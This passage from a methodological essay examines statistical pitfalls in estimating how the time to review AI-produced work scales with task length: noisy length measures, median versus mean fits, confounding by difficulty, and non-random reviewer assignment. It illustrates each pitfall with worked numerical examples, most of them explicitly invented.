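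Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, and recorded 286 successful attempts. That is between three and four per task, excluding 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated themselves. Averaging n independent times for a task divides the error variance by n. Suppose individual times for the same task have a standard deviation of 0.8 in logs, an invented figure. If true lengths have a standard deviation of 1.0 in logs, the attenuation factor is 0.61 with one timing per task and 0.86 with four.

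Kwa and colleagues also tested how noisy timings affect their forecasts of AI progress. They multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed variation in people's times. Adding noise in this way can also help correct an exponent. In the illustration above, the slope is 0.8, and adding the same amount of noise again lowers it to 1/1.5 = 0.67. The reciprocals of these slopes are 1.25 and 1.5. Because the reciprocal rises linearly with the noise variance, removing the original noise would lower it from 1.25 to 1, the true value. This method, called simulation extrapolation, works only if the size of the original noise is known, which requires repeated timings of the same task.

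Some errors in METR's task lengths are systematic and push the estimated exponent up. METR rates length using only successful attempts, 286 out of about 460. Kwa and colleagues expect this to make the ratings too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeed. If a true 16-hour task is rated at 12 hours while one-hour tasks are rated correctly, a true exponent of 1 would be estimated as ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 1.12.

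Short tasks have the opposite problem. In 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. If half of a ten-minute task is overhead like this, the work itself takes about five minutes. Whether to subtract the overhead depends on what "length" means, but leaving it in makes the range of lengths narrower than the range of work, which again makes the slope steeper. Noisy lengths therefore don't necessarily make a measured exponent too low.

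### A second measurement as an instrument

The standard remedy for random errors is to measure each length twice, independently, and use one measurement as an instrument for the other. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true length but not to the errors in the first measurement or to the scatter in review times. Call the two measured log lengths w₁ and w₂. The procedure has three steps:

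1. Regress log review time on w₂.
2. Regress w₁ on w₂.
3. Divide the slope from step 1 by the slope from step 2.

With the illustrative values and a true exponent of 1, the slope in step 1 is 0.8. The slope in step 2 is also 0.8, because w₂ predicts w₁ only through the true length they share. Their ratio is therefore 1, which matches the true exponent. In general, the ratio is β Var(x) / Var(x) = β. This method doesn't require knowing the size of the errors in advance. If both measurements are equally noisy, the correlation between them estimates the attenuation factor.

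The new timings that Zeinali and colleagues published in October 2026 nearly meet this requirement, because different experts supplied the times with and without AI for each GDPval task. OpenAI's original figures would be a third measurement. The most promising pair is the time without AI and OpenAI's figure, since the two came from different people.

The time with AI is a riskier instrument because an expert who works with AI spends part of that time checking its output. A task whose output is unusually hard to check will have both a long time with AI and a long review time. The instrument is then related to the scatter in review times, and the estimated exponent is too high. The time AI saves doesn't cause a problem, even if it is proportionally greater on long tasks, because a constant power of length cancels in step 3.

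It is also unclear whether the new figures are recorded times or estimates. Zeinali and colleagues call them recorded times in their methods, but an appendix refers to time estimates, with a median of 2.34 hours. OpenAI's median for the same tasks is 5 hours. A constant factor of two between the measures would change only k. But if both sets are judgements of how long a task should take, they may share errors, because a task with a hidden difficulty looks short to everyone. If they share half of their error variance, the illustrative exponent is 1/1.125 = 0.89, which is better than 0.8 but still too low.

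The larger obstacle is that OpenAI hasn't released its times for individual tasks, so there is no review time T to use in step 1. The experts' times for checking their own work could replace it, but the resulting exponent would apply only to self-checking. Regressing an expert's checking time on the same expert's total time would be misleading, because a slow worker is slow at both. Using the other expert's total time as an instrument would help correct for this.

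### Typical time and average time

Even with perfect lengths, it matters what the fitted line is a line of. Least squares on logarithms estimates the average of ln T at each length. Converted back into minutes, this is the geometric mean, which for log-normal times equals the median. Someone who has to staff 200 reviews needs the ordinary average, because the total is 200 times the average. The average is higher than the median, since a few reviews take very long. For log-normal times,

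mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of ln T among tasks of the same length. If σ is the same at every length, the mean and the median grow with the same exponent. At σ = 0.8, a budget based on medians is too small by a constant factor of 1.38, which is easy to correct.

If the scatter grows with length, the exponents differ. Suppose that the variance rises in a straight line with log length, σ² = s₀ + s₁ ln L. Substituting this into the formula gives

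ln(mean) = ln k + s₀/2 + (β + s₁/2) ln L

so the exponent of the mean exceeds the exponent of the median by s₁/2. The table uses invented values: a median of 15 minutes for a one-hour task, a median exponent of 0.9, and a σ that rises from 0.5 at one hour to 1.0 at 16 hours. This makes s₁ equal to 0.27 and the exponent of the mean about 1.04.

| Task length | σ | Median review time | Mean review time |
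|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 15 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 16 hours | 1.00 | 3.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 160 hours | 1.27 | 24 hours | 54 hours |

Median review time grows more slowly than task length, while mean review time grows slightly faster than task length. Researchers who report only one exponent should say whether it describes the median or the mean. Scatter could instead shrink with length if long reviews consist of many separate checks whose unexpectedly long and short times cancel out, and the mean would then have the lower exponent.

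### Fitting the average directly

In *The Log of Gravity* (2006), Santos Silva and Tenreyro raised this problem for economists who study trade. These economists fit power laws that relate the trade between two countries to the size of their economies and the distance between them. When the scatter depends on those variables, taking logarithms first gives the wrong exponents for average trade, and no amount of data corrects them. Santos Silva and Tenreyro proposed fitting the average itself. Applied to review time, their method chooses k and β so that

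Σ(Tᵢ − kLᵢ^β) = 0 and Σ(Tᵢ − kLᵢ^β) ln Lᵢ = 0

The method is called Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood because these are the equations one would solve if T were a count that followed a Poisson distribution. Review times don't have to be counts or follow that distribution, because the method only requires the formula for the average to be right. It also works with recorded times of zero, which have no logarithm.

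The logarithmic and Poisson fits can give different exponents for the same reviews. In an invented sample, two one-hour tasks take 10 and 22.5 minutes to review, and two 16-hour tasks take 60 and 540 minutes. The logarithmic fit goes through the geometric means, 15 and 180 minutes, so its exponent is ln 12 / ln 16 = 0.90. The Poisson fit goes through the ordinary means, 16.25 and 300 minutes, so its exponent is 1.05.

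The drawback of the Poisson fit is that it measures misses in minutes rather than percentages, so a handful of very long reviews can determine the answer. It also doesn't correct for errors in length. A gap between the logarithmic and Poisson exponents doesn't prove that the scatter grows, because a curve that isn't a power law can also produce a gap. Suppose every review takes 20 minutes of start-up time plus 12 minutes per hour of work, with no scatter. In a sample with sixteen one-hour tasks, eight two-hour tasks, four four-hour tasks, two eight-hour tasks and one 16-hour task, the logarithmic fit gives an exponent of 0.62 and the Poisson fit gives 0.66, because the Poisson fit gives more weight to long reviews, where start-up time matters less.

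### Fits to grouped data

Many analysts sort the tasks by length, divide them into groups and fit a line to one summary point per group. Fitting medians, as in Athenian's fit with a power of 2/3, gives an exponent that describes the typical review, while fitting means gives one closer to the exponent needed for budgeting. Plotting both the medians and the means shows whether they diverge.

Grouping tasks by their noisy length hides the scatter within each group but doesn't remove attenuation. With the illustrative values, tasks that appear 2.7 times as long as the typical task are on average only 2.2 times as long, so the group's summary point is misplaced however many tasks the group contains. Grouping by a second, independent measurement of length would remove the attenuation, because that measurement would then serve as an instrument.

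A different kind of grouping comes from research on cities, where the power law relates a quantity such as income or patents to population. Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, computes an exponent for every pair of cities. In terms of reviews, this is

ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(L₂/L₁)

He then averages these exponents over pairs with a similar size ratio. If noise doubles one of the two times, the exponent is off by 1 for a pair whose lengths differ by a factor of 2, but by only 0.15 for a pair whose lengths differ by a factor of 100. For incomes in British cities, most pairs with a ratio above about 100 gave an exponent within 0.1 of 1. If the average keeps changing as the ratio grows, that is a sign that no single exponent fits the data. Applying this method to review times would require tasks with a very wide range of lengths. Even in GDPval, only pairs that match one of the shortest tasks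 with one of the longest would have a ratio above 100.

### Testing whether the exponent is 1

The usual test is to compute a 95% confidence interval around the slope of the logarithmic fit and see whether it contains 1. The interval is valid only if the assumptions about scatter hold, and Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, examined how much depends on those assumptions. They took 15 datasets on cities in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Brazil and the OECD countries, and fitted five models to each. All five have the same power law for the average. They differ in the scatter around it, which they describe by

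variance = γ × mean^δ

A δ of 1 is typical when a quantity is the sum of many random parts, and a δ of 2 when it is the product of independent random factors. If a review consists of many separate checks with unpredictable durations, δ should be near 1. If reviewers differ only in speed, each review's duration is multiplied by a factor specific to the reviewer, and δ should be near 2.

The first two models have log-normal scatter, one with δ fixed at 2, which is equivalent to least squares on logarithms, and one with δ free. The next two have bell-shaped scatter on the original scale, one with δ fixed at 1 and one with δ free. The last, which Leitão and colleagues call the person model, assigns patents or dollars to people at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of their city. It gives the same exponent as the Poisson method.

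To test for linearity, they fitted each model twice, once with β free and once with β fixed at 1, and compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that here rises with better fit and falls with each extra parameter. They called a relation nonlinear only if freeing β improved the score by more than 6. The table gives the exponents for five of the datasets and omits the bell-shaped model with fixed δ.

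| Dataset | Least squares on logs | Log-normal, δ free | Bell-shaped, δ free | Person model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, US | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 | Superlinear |
| Road length, US | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Sublinear |
| Cinema attendance, EU | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.06 | Inconclusive |
| Theatres, EU | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.09 | Inconclusive |
| AIDS deaths, Brazil | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.04 | Sublinear |

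Across the 15 datasets, they found four linear, four superlinear and three sublinear relations, and could not decide the other four. None of the five models was compatible with the data in 12 of the datasets. For those 12, they reached a verdict only when the better log-normal model and the better bell-shaped model agreed.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much weight each city gets. Least squares on logarithms gives a village the same weight as a city of a million, and there are far more villages. Half of Brazil's people live in its 201 largest municipalities, which are only 3.6% of all municipalities. For AIDS deaths, the logarithmic fit describes the many small places, where deaths grow sublinearly with population, and the person model describes the large ones, where growth is roughly linear. Similarly, small code changes are so common that a logarithmic fit mainly describes them,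 while large changes may take up much of the reviewing time.

Hatna (2017), in *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales*, used both least squares and the method of Leitão and colleagues. For the number of people with academic degrees in England and Wales, least squares gave superlinear growth with city size, while the newer method gave linear growth. A study of review time should report both fits. If their exponents fall on different sides of 1, I would not trust either as a test of linearity.

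### When the definition of size moves the exponent

City researchers also have to decide where a city ends. Leitão and colleagues cite an analysis of carbon dioxide emissions in which the exponent was above or below 1 depending on whether the analysis used city boundaries or metropolitan areas. Barthelemy reports that exponents for other quantities also change with the definition, although many British indicators stay linear under any definition. The choice can be quite arbitrary. Hatna defined American cities by population density and picked the threshold that best matched a land-cover map, but Baltimore and Washington tended to merge at that threshold, so he raised it to keep them apart.

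Researchers studying review time must similarly decide what counts as one task. In the fixed-cost example, a one-hour task takes 32 minutes to review and a four-hour task takes 68, so the exponent between them is 0.54. Four separate one-hour tasks take 128 minutes. If a company records those four tasks as one four-hour project, the exponent between one and four hours becomes 1, even though the reviewers did the same work.

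Whose time defines the length can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code and compared their times with those of the code's maintainers. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed minor changes. The second problem is four times as long as the first by the maintainers' times but only 1.4 times as long by the contractors'. If the second problem took, hypothetically, twice as long to review as the first, the exponent would be 0.5 using the maintainers' times and 2.1 using the contractors'.

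## What if longer tasks are also harder to check?

If the long tasks in a sample are harder to check per hour of task length than the short ones, a regression of review time on length counts the extra review time from that difficulty as an effect of length, and measuring length more accurately doesn't correct this.

A task's difficulty here means how much review time it needs per hour of length, compared with other tasks of the same length. The tasks compared must be the same length because a fixed start-up time alone can make review time per hour fall as tasks get longer.

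Work that is hard to do can be easy to check, and vice versa. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A historian can write a page of claims from memory in twenty minutes, but a fact-checker may need a day to trace them.

### The bias formula

Let D be a score for difficulty and γ the rise in log review time per point of D:

ln T = α + β ln L + γD + e

Suppose that difficulty rises on average by δ points for each unit of ln L, which means each time length grows by a factor of 2.72:

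D = d + δ ln L + v

If e and v are unrelated to length, substituting the second equation into the first gives

ln T = (α + γd) + (β + γδ) ln L + (γv + e)

A regression that leaves out D therefore estimates β + γδ instead of β. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarize the bias as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance", where γ is the impact and δ is the imbalance. They note that the formula holds whether or not the regression has a causal meaning.

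In the table, which uses invented values, β is 1, γ is 0.5 and a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to review.

| How difficulty changes with length | δ | Estimated slope | Review of a 16-hour task | Review of a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks are harder | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7.0 hours | 110 hours |
| No change | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 hours | 40 hours |
| Long tasks are routine | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 hours | 14 hours |

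In all three rows, doubling a task's length without changing its difficulty doubles its review time. The slopes differ only because the kinds of tasks that are long differ from row to row.

There is some evidence for the first row. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's longer tasks tend to be messier, meaning less clearly structured, and that few of the short tasks are messy. The third row would fit a company whose longest jobs are converting files or renaming a function throughout a program. The sign of δ could also change within one dataset. In *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs*, Lopes and Ossher (2015) examined about 31,000 programs and found that some structural features grow faster than program size, others grow more slowly, and some change direction.

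### Ratings of difficulty

If a researcher could measure D exactly, adding it to the regression would remove the bias. The closest measurement for AI work is in GDPval, where experts rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5. Patwardhan and colleagues report a mean of 3.32 and a standard deviation of 0.95 for the 220 public tasks. The lower quartile and the median are both 3, so at least a quarter of the tasks were rated 3. However, the experts rated how hard each task is to do, not how hard the result is to check. They also rated by the standards of their own occupation, so a 3 from an accountant may not mean the same as a 3 from a film editor.

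Even a rating of the right thing would be noisy, and a noisy control removes only part of the bias. If λ is the share of the variation in ratings among tasks of equal length that reflects true difficulty, the estimated slope is

β + γδ(1 − λ)

This share is smaller than the overall reliability of the ratings because length already accounts for some of the true variation. Suppose 60% of the variance in GDPval's ratings reflected true difficulty in checking, and δ were 0.4. With GDPval's spread of lengths, λ would be only 0.5. If the true exponent were 1, controlling for the rating would then reduce the slope from 1.2 to 1.1.

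A larger sample makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the confidence interval around the biased estimate. With a scatter of 0.8 in log review time, the 95% confidence interval around 1.1 runs from about 0.98 to 1.22 for 220 reviews, and from 1.06 to 1.14 for 2,000. Only the second interval excludes 1, so the larger study would appear to show superlinear growth that doesn't exist. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same pattern in simulations of social-science studies. The rate of false findings was highest, approaching 100% in some cases, when samples were large and the measurements only moderately reliable.

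### The AI's success rate as a proxy

Another candidate for D is how often AI systems fail at a task. This is cheaper than expert ratings and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it too measures the difficulty of doing the work. The failure rate also rises with length even if every hour of work is equally hard. A system with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour fails at 5% of one-hour tasks and 56% of 16-hour tasks.

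Success falls as tasks get longer. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI models did best against human experts on tasks of up to two hours, and steadily worse on longer ones. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which introduces a test environment for AI assistants, compared 120 tasks from six families and measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Within a family, the average success rate of eight models was 43 percentage points lower for the longest tasks than for the shortest. Length itself may not be the cause, according to the paper, because longer tasks may also require more search, more changes of state or stricter safety constraints.

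If longer tasks have more parts that must agree with each other, AI systems could fail at them more often and reviewers could take longer to check them. Success rate would then be a proxy for something that length causes, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

### Controls that length itself causes

In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) explain which variables belong in a regression. A confounder is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and controlling for it reduces bias. A mediator is a variable through which the cause produces its effect. Controlling for a mediator blocks the effect, and controlling for a proxy of a mediator partly blocks it.

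The number of links between parts is the mediator that matters most for review time. Suppose, with invented values, that review time is proportional to L^0.8 × N^0.2, where L is length and N is the number of links, and that N grows on average as L². Doubling the length then quadruples the links and multiplies review time by 2^0.8 × 4^0.2 = 2.30, so the overall exponent for length is 1.2. A regression that also includes ln N gives an exponent of only 0.8. A researcher who relied on that regression would report sublinear growth because she had held constant the number of links, which makes long work slow to check.

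The bias formula can't be used to find this mistake, because it gives the same result whether N is a confounder or a mediator. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.2 and δ = 2, that result is 1.2. Whether 1.2 is right depends on why longer tasks have more links. If a contract has more cross-references because it has more clauses, length is the cause and 1.2 is right. If tax agreements are both longer and more tangled than leases, the type of contract causes both, and 1.2 is too high. Both explanations probably apply to most collections of contracts.

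Dividing the number of links by the number of parts, or by the number of possible pairs, doesn't solve the problem either. If every part must agree with every other, the share of possible pairs that need checking stays constant as the work grows, but the number of links per part rises. If each part depends on four others, the number of links per part stays constant, but the share of pairs falls from 44% with ten parts to 21% with twenty. So a researcher would have to know whether the interaction model holds before choosing the control she needs to test it.

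Software researchers had a similar argument about the size of classes, the units that make up many programs. According to Lopes and Ossher, El Emam and colleagues found in 2001 that controlling for class size largely removed the correlation between faults and structural measures such as coupling, which is how much classes depend on each other. Evanco objected that it makes no sense to raise coupling while holding lines of code constant, because coupling usually requires extra lines. *Does class size matter?* (2021) tested size as a mediator instead of assuming it is a confounder.

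Pull requests provide an example with much more data. In *Pull Request Latency Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) fitted several models of the time from submission to closing. They reported the effect of size in standard deviations of log time per standard deviation of log lines changed. Among 2.4 million pull requests, the effect was 0.16 when the model included only what is known at submission. It fell to 0.08 when they added events during review, such as comments, and to 0.06 among requests with comments when they also added the number of comments and the time to first response. Large changes plausibly attract more comments, and time to first response is part of the total time. The added controls may not explain the whole drop, because the later models also use size at closing instead of at submission, and the last model covers fewer requests. These controls are reasonable for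 ranking the factors, which was the study's aim, but an exponent from the later models would be too low.

In the first model, the length of the written description had a larger effect (0.20) than the number of lines (0.16). Zhang and colleagues suggest that a long description may indicate a complex change. But larger changes also need longer descriptions, so description length is an imperfect control for difficulty.

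### When the biased slope is the useful one

A manager forecasting next year's review time may not need the causal exponent. If next year's longer tasks are harder to check in the same way as this year's, the slope of 1.2 gives the right budget. If she corrected it to 1, she would budget 40 hours to review a 160-hour task that needs 110.

This works only if δ stays the same. Suppose companies hand their long routine jobs to AI first, so the new 160-hour tasks are mostly file conversions. According to the third row of the table, each needs 14 hours of review, so the manager has budgeted nearly eight times as much as necessary.

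Any decision that changes a task's length but not its content requires the causal exponent. For example, a company might consider splitting a 16-hour task into four parts of four hours each. With the slope of 1.2, reviewing the whole takes 418 minutes and reviewing four typical four-hour tasks takes 317, so splitting appears to reduce review time by 24%. But the parts of a difficult 16-hour task are as difficult as the whole. If the true exponent is 1, reviewing them still takes 418 minutes in total, and the company saves no time. For the same reason, a slope of 1.2 in ordinary data doesn't support the interaction model unless the researcher can rule out that something else makes long tasks harder.

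The cleanest solution is to run an experiment with tasks built to differ in length but not in difficulty. Partial remedies exist for data collected for other purposes.

### Comparisons within a template or an author

Tasks made from the same template are probably more alike in difficulty than tasks in general. Suppose bank reconciliations of 1 and 2 hours take 10 and 20 minutes to review, and valuation models of 8 and 16 hours take 160 and 320 minutes. Within each type, review time doubles when length doubles. A line fitted to all four points on log-log axes has a slope of 1.3 because the longer type takes twice as much review per hour of work. Giving each type its own intercept (a fixed effect) brings the slope back to 1.

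*InteractiveWorld* used this method for AI success, with an intercept for each of its six families. The method assumes that long and short tasks from one template are equally difficult, but the paper's warning about search and safety constraints gives reason to doubt that. For GDPval, occupation could serve as a loose template, since the public set has five tasks per occupation. This would also account for experts in different occupations using the rating scale differently.

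Comparing tasks within a template makes the attenuation from noisy lengths worse, because tasks from one template tend to have similar lengths. Suppose that log lengths have a standard deviation of 1.0 overall but 0.5 within a template, and that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true exponent is 1, the within-template slope is 0.5. The slope across all tasks, with the confounding from the first row of the table, is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is closer to the truth only because the confounding and the attenuation happen to nearly cancel. A researcher who switched to the within-template comparison would therefore make the estimate much worse unless she also had a second measurement of each length to use as an instrument.

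Comparing changes by the same author removes differences between authors, such as how clearly they write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 196,212 pull requests from one software company. The study gave each author and each calendar month its own intercept, and controlled for the number of lines and files. It aimed to compare AI-written changes with others, so its results table gives the effect of AI authorship but not the coefficient for size. That coefficient would be an exponent relating review time to lines changed within each author's work, although it would hold the number of files constant and measure review time as elapsed time.

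Their results can be used to test whether AI authorship confounds the estimate. After the company set a productivity target in June 2025, AI-written changes were 0.45 log points larger than others, and took 0.18 log points longer from first human review to merge than others of the same size. If half the changes were AI-written and log sizes had a standard deviation of 1.5, the share written by AI would rise by 0.05 per unit of log size. Leaving out AI authorship would then bias the exponent by 0.18 × 0.05, or less than 0.01, which is negligible. The method still assumes that an author's large and small changes are equally difficult per line, which is doubtful if her small changes are mostly bug fixes and her large ones new features. He and colleagues warn that unmeasured complexity may remain.

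### Rules about size

A rule that forces authors to split their work could provide a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to difficulty changes the length. Suppose a company bans changes of more than 400 lines, and authors start submitting 800-line changes in two halves. Under the power law, the total review time for those 800 lines is multiplied by 2^(1 − β). It rises by 15% if β is 0.8 and falls by 13% if β is 1.2. Changes that were always under 400 lines can serve as a comparison group to check whether reviewers got faster or slower for other reasons.

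This design assumes that the rule affects review time only by changing the size of submissions. That assumption fails if authors get exemptions for the hardest changes or leave out tests to stay under the limit. It also fails if the same person reviews both halves of a split submission and still remembers the first, because this saves some of the start-up time a separate task would require.

Such a rule may not even change size in the expected direction. The company studied by He and colleagues set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which rewards splitting because two small changes count twice as much as one large one. But the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. At the same time, the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review expanded.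 Comparing review times before and after the company set the target would therefore reveal very little about how length affects review time.

He and colleagues were right not to control for these changes in reviewing when they estimated how AI adoption affects output. Adoption helped cause the changes, so controlling for them would have removed part of its effect from the estimate.

### How strong would the confounding have to be?

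When no remedy is available, a researcher can calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to change her conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate this with a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of favourable attitudes to peace. People in village centres may have been both more exposed to attacks and more inclined to peace. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain the whole result. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

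The review-time slope falls from 1.2 to 1 only if γδ = 0.2. If one point of difficulty multiplies review time by 1.65 (γ = 0.5), difficulty would have to rise by 0.92 points for each tenfold increase in length.

Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of D. The robustness value is the share of the remaining variation, in both review time and length, that a confounder would have to explain to change the estimate by a given fraction q. It can be calculated from the estimate's t-value (the slope divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, which here are the number of tasks minus two:

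f = q × t / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

If the slope is 1.2, the scatter in log review time is 0.8 and log lengths have GDPval's spread of 1.06, then reducing the slope to 1 means a q of one sixth, which gives an f of 0.265 and a robustness value of 23%. Reducing the slope to zero gives an f of 1.59 and a robustness value of 77%. Difficulty is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole increase in review time with length. But a robustness value of 23% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.48 between difficulty and log length, and the same correlation between difficulty and review time among tasks of equal length. Correlations of that size would not be surprising, so a slope of 1.2 from such data would be weak evidence that length itself causes superlinear growth. More reviews wouldn't help, because the t-value grows with the square root of the degrees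 of freedom, leaving f about the same.

OpenAI could check part of this, since it has both a difficulty rating and a length for every GDPval task. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal comparisons between measured and unmeasured variables can mislead, and offer a formal bound instead. So if the ratings turn out to be weakly related to length, that alone would not show that an unmeasured kind of difficulty probably is too. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) also warns that older methods of sensitivity analysis can give wrong answers when the controls are correlated with the omitted variable. The number of files in a code change, for example, is surely correlated with its difficulty.

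If several people review each task, the calculation should use the average review time per task, because length varies only between tasks. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the method to such data. Averaging removes much of the variation between reviewers, so the same difference in difficulty explains a larger share of the remaining variation. A robustness value of 23% for averages is therefore less reassuring than 23% for single reviews.

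## What if reviewers are not assigned at random?

A regression that pools all the reviews underestimates the exponent if the people who review long tasks work faster than those who review short ones, and overestimates it if they work more slowly. Reviewer speed is an omitted variable, like difficulty, but it is easier to control for because the records usually name the reviewer and the same person reviews many pieces of work.

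### How long tasks get different reviewers

Code reviewers are rarely chosen at random. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe selecting suitable reviewers as a standard step before the code is checked. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers should know the code, have reviewing experience and not have too much other work. Each of these criteria can create a correlation between who reviews a change and how long the change is.

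Managers may reserve long or risky work for senior staff. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) similarly recommends that, for code written by AI agents, junior developers or bots review documentation edits and experienced reviewers handle system-level changes. It also cites research at Meta on software that recommends reviewers based partly on their workload and response times. With such a tool, a reviewer's speed directly affects which work she gets.

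Reviewers can also ignore a request. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) found that the share of changes with at least one invited reviewer who did not respond ranged from 16% in LibreOffice to 66% in Android. The study lists the size of the change as a possible reason, citing early evidence that small changes are easier to review. If slow or busy people avoid large changes, mostly fast reviewers are left to review them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that overloaded reviewers may also accept a request and then approve the change superficially. This makes them look fast.

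People who know a project well tend to review its large changes, and they need less start-up time. If that is their only advantage, the exponent changes little. In the fixed-cost example, suppose start-up takes 20 minutes for a newcomer and 5 for someone who knows the project. The exponent between a one-hour and an eight-hour task is 0.62 if newcomers review both, and 0.55 if someone who knows the project reviews the longer one. Familiarity affects the exponent more if it makes the whole review faster.

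### An exponent of 0.6 from two linear reviewers

In this invented example, reviewer A handles tasks of 1 and 2 hours, and reviewer B, who is twice as fast, handles tasks of 4 and 8 hours. The logarithms are base 2 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Reviewer | Task length L | Review time T | log₂ L | log₂(T/12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 hours | 24 minutes | 1 | 1 |
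| B | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 hours | 48 minutes | 3 | 2 |

Each reviewer takes twice as long on a task of twice the length, so both have an exponent of exactly 1. In the pooled data, log length averages 1.5 and log time averages 1. The products of the deviations from these averages are 1.5, 0, 0 and 1.5, which add up to 3, and the squared deviations of log length add up to 5. The least-squares slope is therefore 3/5 = 0.6. The line is too flat because different reviewers handle the 2-hour and 4-hour tasks, and both take 24 minutes.

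With log speed as the omitted variable, the bias formula becomes

pooled slope = β − (slope of log speed on log length)

Here log speed rises by 0.4 for each unit of log length. If B were instead half as fast as A, log speed would fall by 0.4 per unit, and the pooled slope would be 1.4.

The pooled line predicts that a 160-hour task takes 4.5 hours to review, but B would need 16 hours and A would need 32. The prediction is right only if the company can find a reviewer seven times as fast as A.

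Experienced reviewers aren't necessarily faster, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, lists correlations between speed and ability among test takers, including 0.30 for an accountancy exam, −0.25 for the mathematics section of a business-school admission test and −0.65 for a science test. Van der Linden's explanation is that able people manage their time better, speeding up when the time limit is tight and slowing down when it is generous. Senior reviewers without a deadline may therefore be slower than their junior colleagues.

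### How much experts differ in speed

The factor of two in the example is somewhat larger than the gap between the slowest and fastest of four radiologists in a British lung-screening trial. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* gives their average times for reading a case independently as 12.4, 8.8, 7.0 and 8.3 minutes. The standard deviation of the logarithms of these averages is 0.24. Some of the variation may come from differences in the cases, and the radiologists did not submit times for every case.

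The differences in speed between radiologists also depended on whether they had help. When a trained radiographer read the same case alongside them, the slowest radiologist's average fell from 12.4 to 8.6 minutes, while the fastest one's only fell from 7.0 to 6.9. A different radiologist was now the fastest, at 6.2 minutes. Reviewers' speeds without help may therefore be a poor guide to their speeds with an AI assistant.

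Comparing averages can mislead when reviewers get different work. *Time Is Money* timed reporting on CT scans and found that one reader averaged 15.5 minutes and another 19.8, a gap the study attributes to experience. But scans of patients with multiple injuries took 32 minutes on average and wrist scans took 10. A modest difference in the mix of scans could produce a gap of that size between two equally fast readers.

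### Lotteries and crossed designs

The strongest remedy is to assign reviewers by lottery, so that a reviewer's speed is related to task length only by chance. Everyone in the lottery must be competent to review every task, and they should agree to the whole set before they learn which tasks are theirs. If they can decline after finding out, the lottery determines only who is invited, and reviewers who turn down long tasks bring the bias back.

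Even with random assignment, chance can matter a lot when there are few reviewers. Suppose ten people draw lots, five to review one-hour tasks and five to review 16-hour tasks, and their speeds vary as much as those of the four radiologists. The random assignment alone then gives the estimated exponent a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11. More reviews per person don't reduce this error, because it comes from lasting differences in speed between reviewers.

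A crossed design keeps differences in reviewer speed from biasing the estimate by giving every reviewer both short and long tasks. Each reviewer's speed then changes the height of her own line of review time against task length, but not its slope. Having several people review the same task also helps to separate the effect of the task from that of the person. Nobody should review the same task twice, since she would remember it. Random assignment is still useful for deciding which of the long tasks each person gets, and in what order.

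### Reviewer effects and their limits

With existing data, a researcher can fit a separate intercept for each reviewer, as in the comparisons within templates and authors. In the example, this restores the exponent of 1. The dataset described in *The Rise of AI Teammates* would allow this adjustment because it identifies the reviewers of pull requests by AI agents, but its timestamps record elapsed time rather than time spent reviewing.

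The method fails when no reviewer handles more than one length. Suppose reviewer A reviews only 1-hour tasks, in 12 minutes each, and reviewer B only 8-hour tasks, in 48 minutes each. If they are equally fast, the exponent is ln 4 / ln 8 = 0.67. It is 1 if B is twice as fast, and 1.19 if B is three times as fast. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and more reviews of the same kind wouldn't help choose between them.

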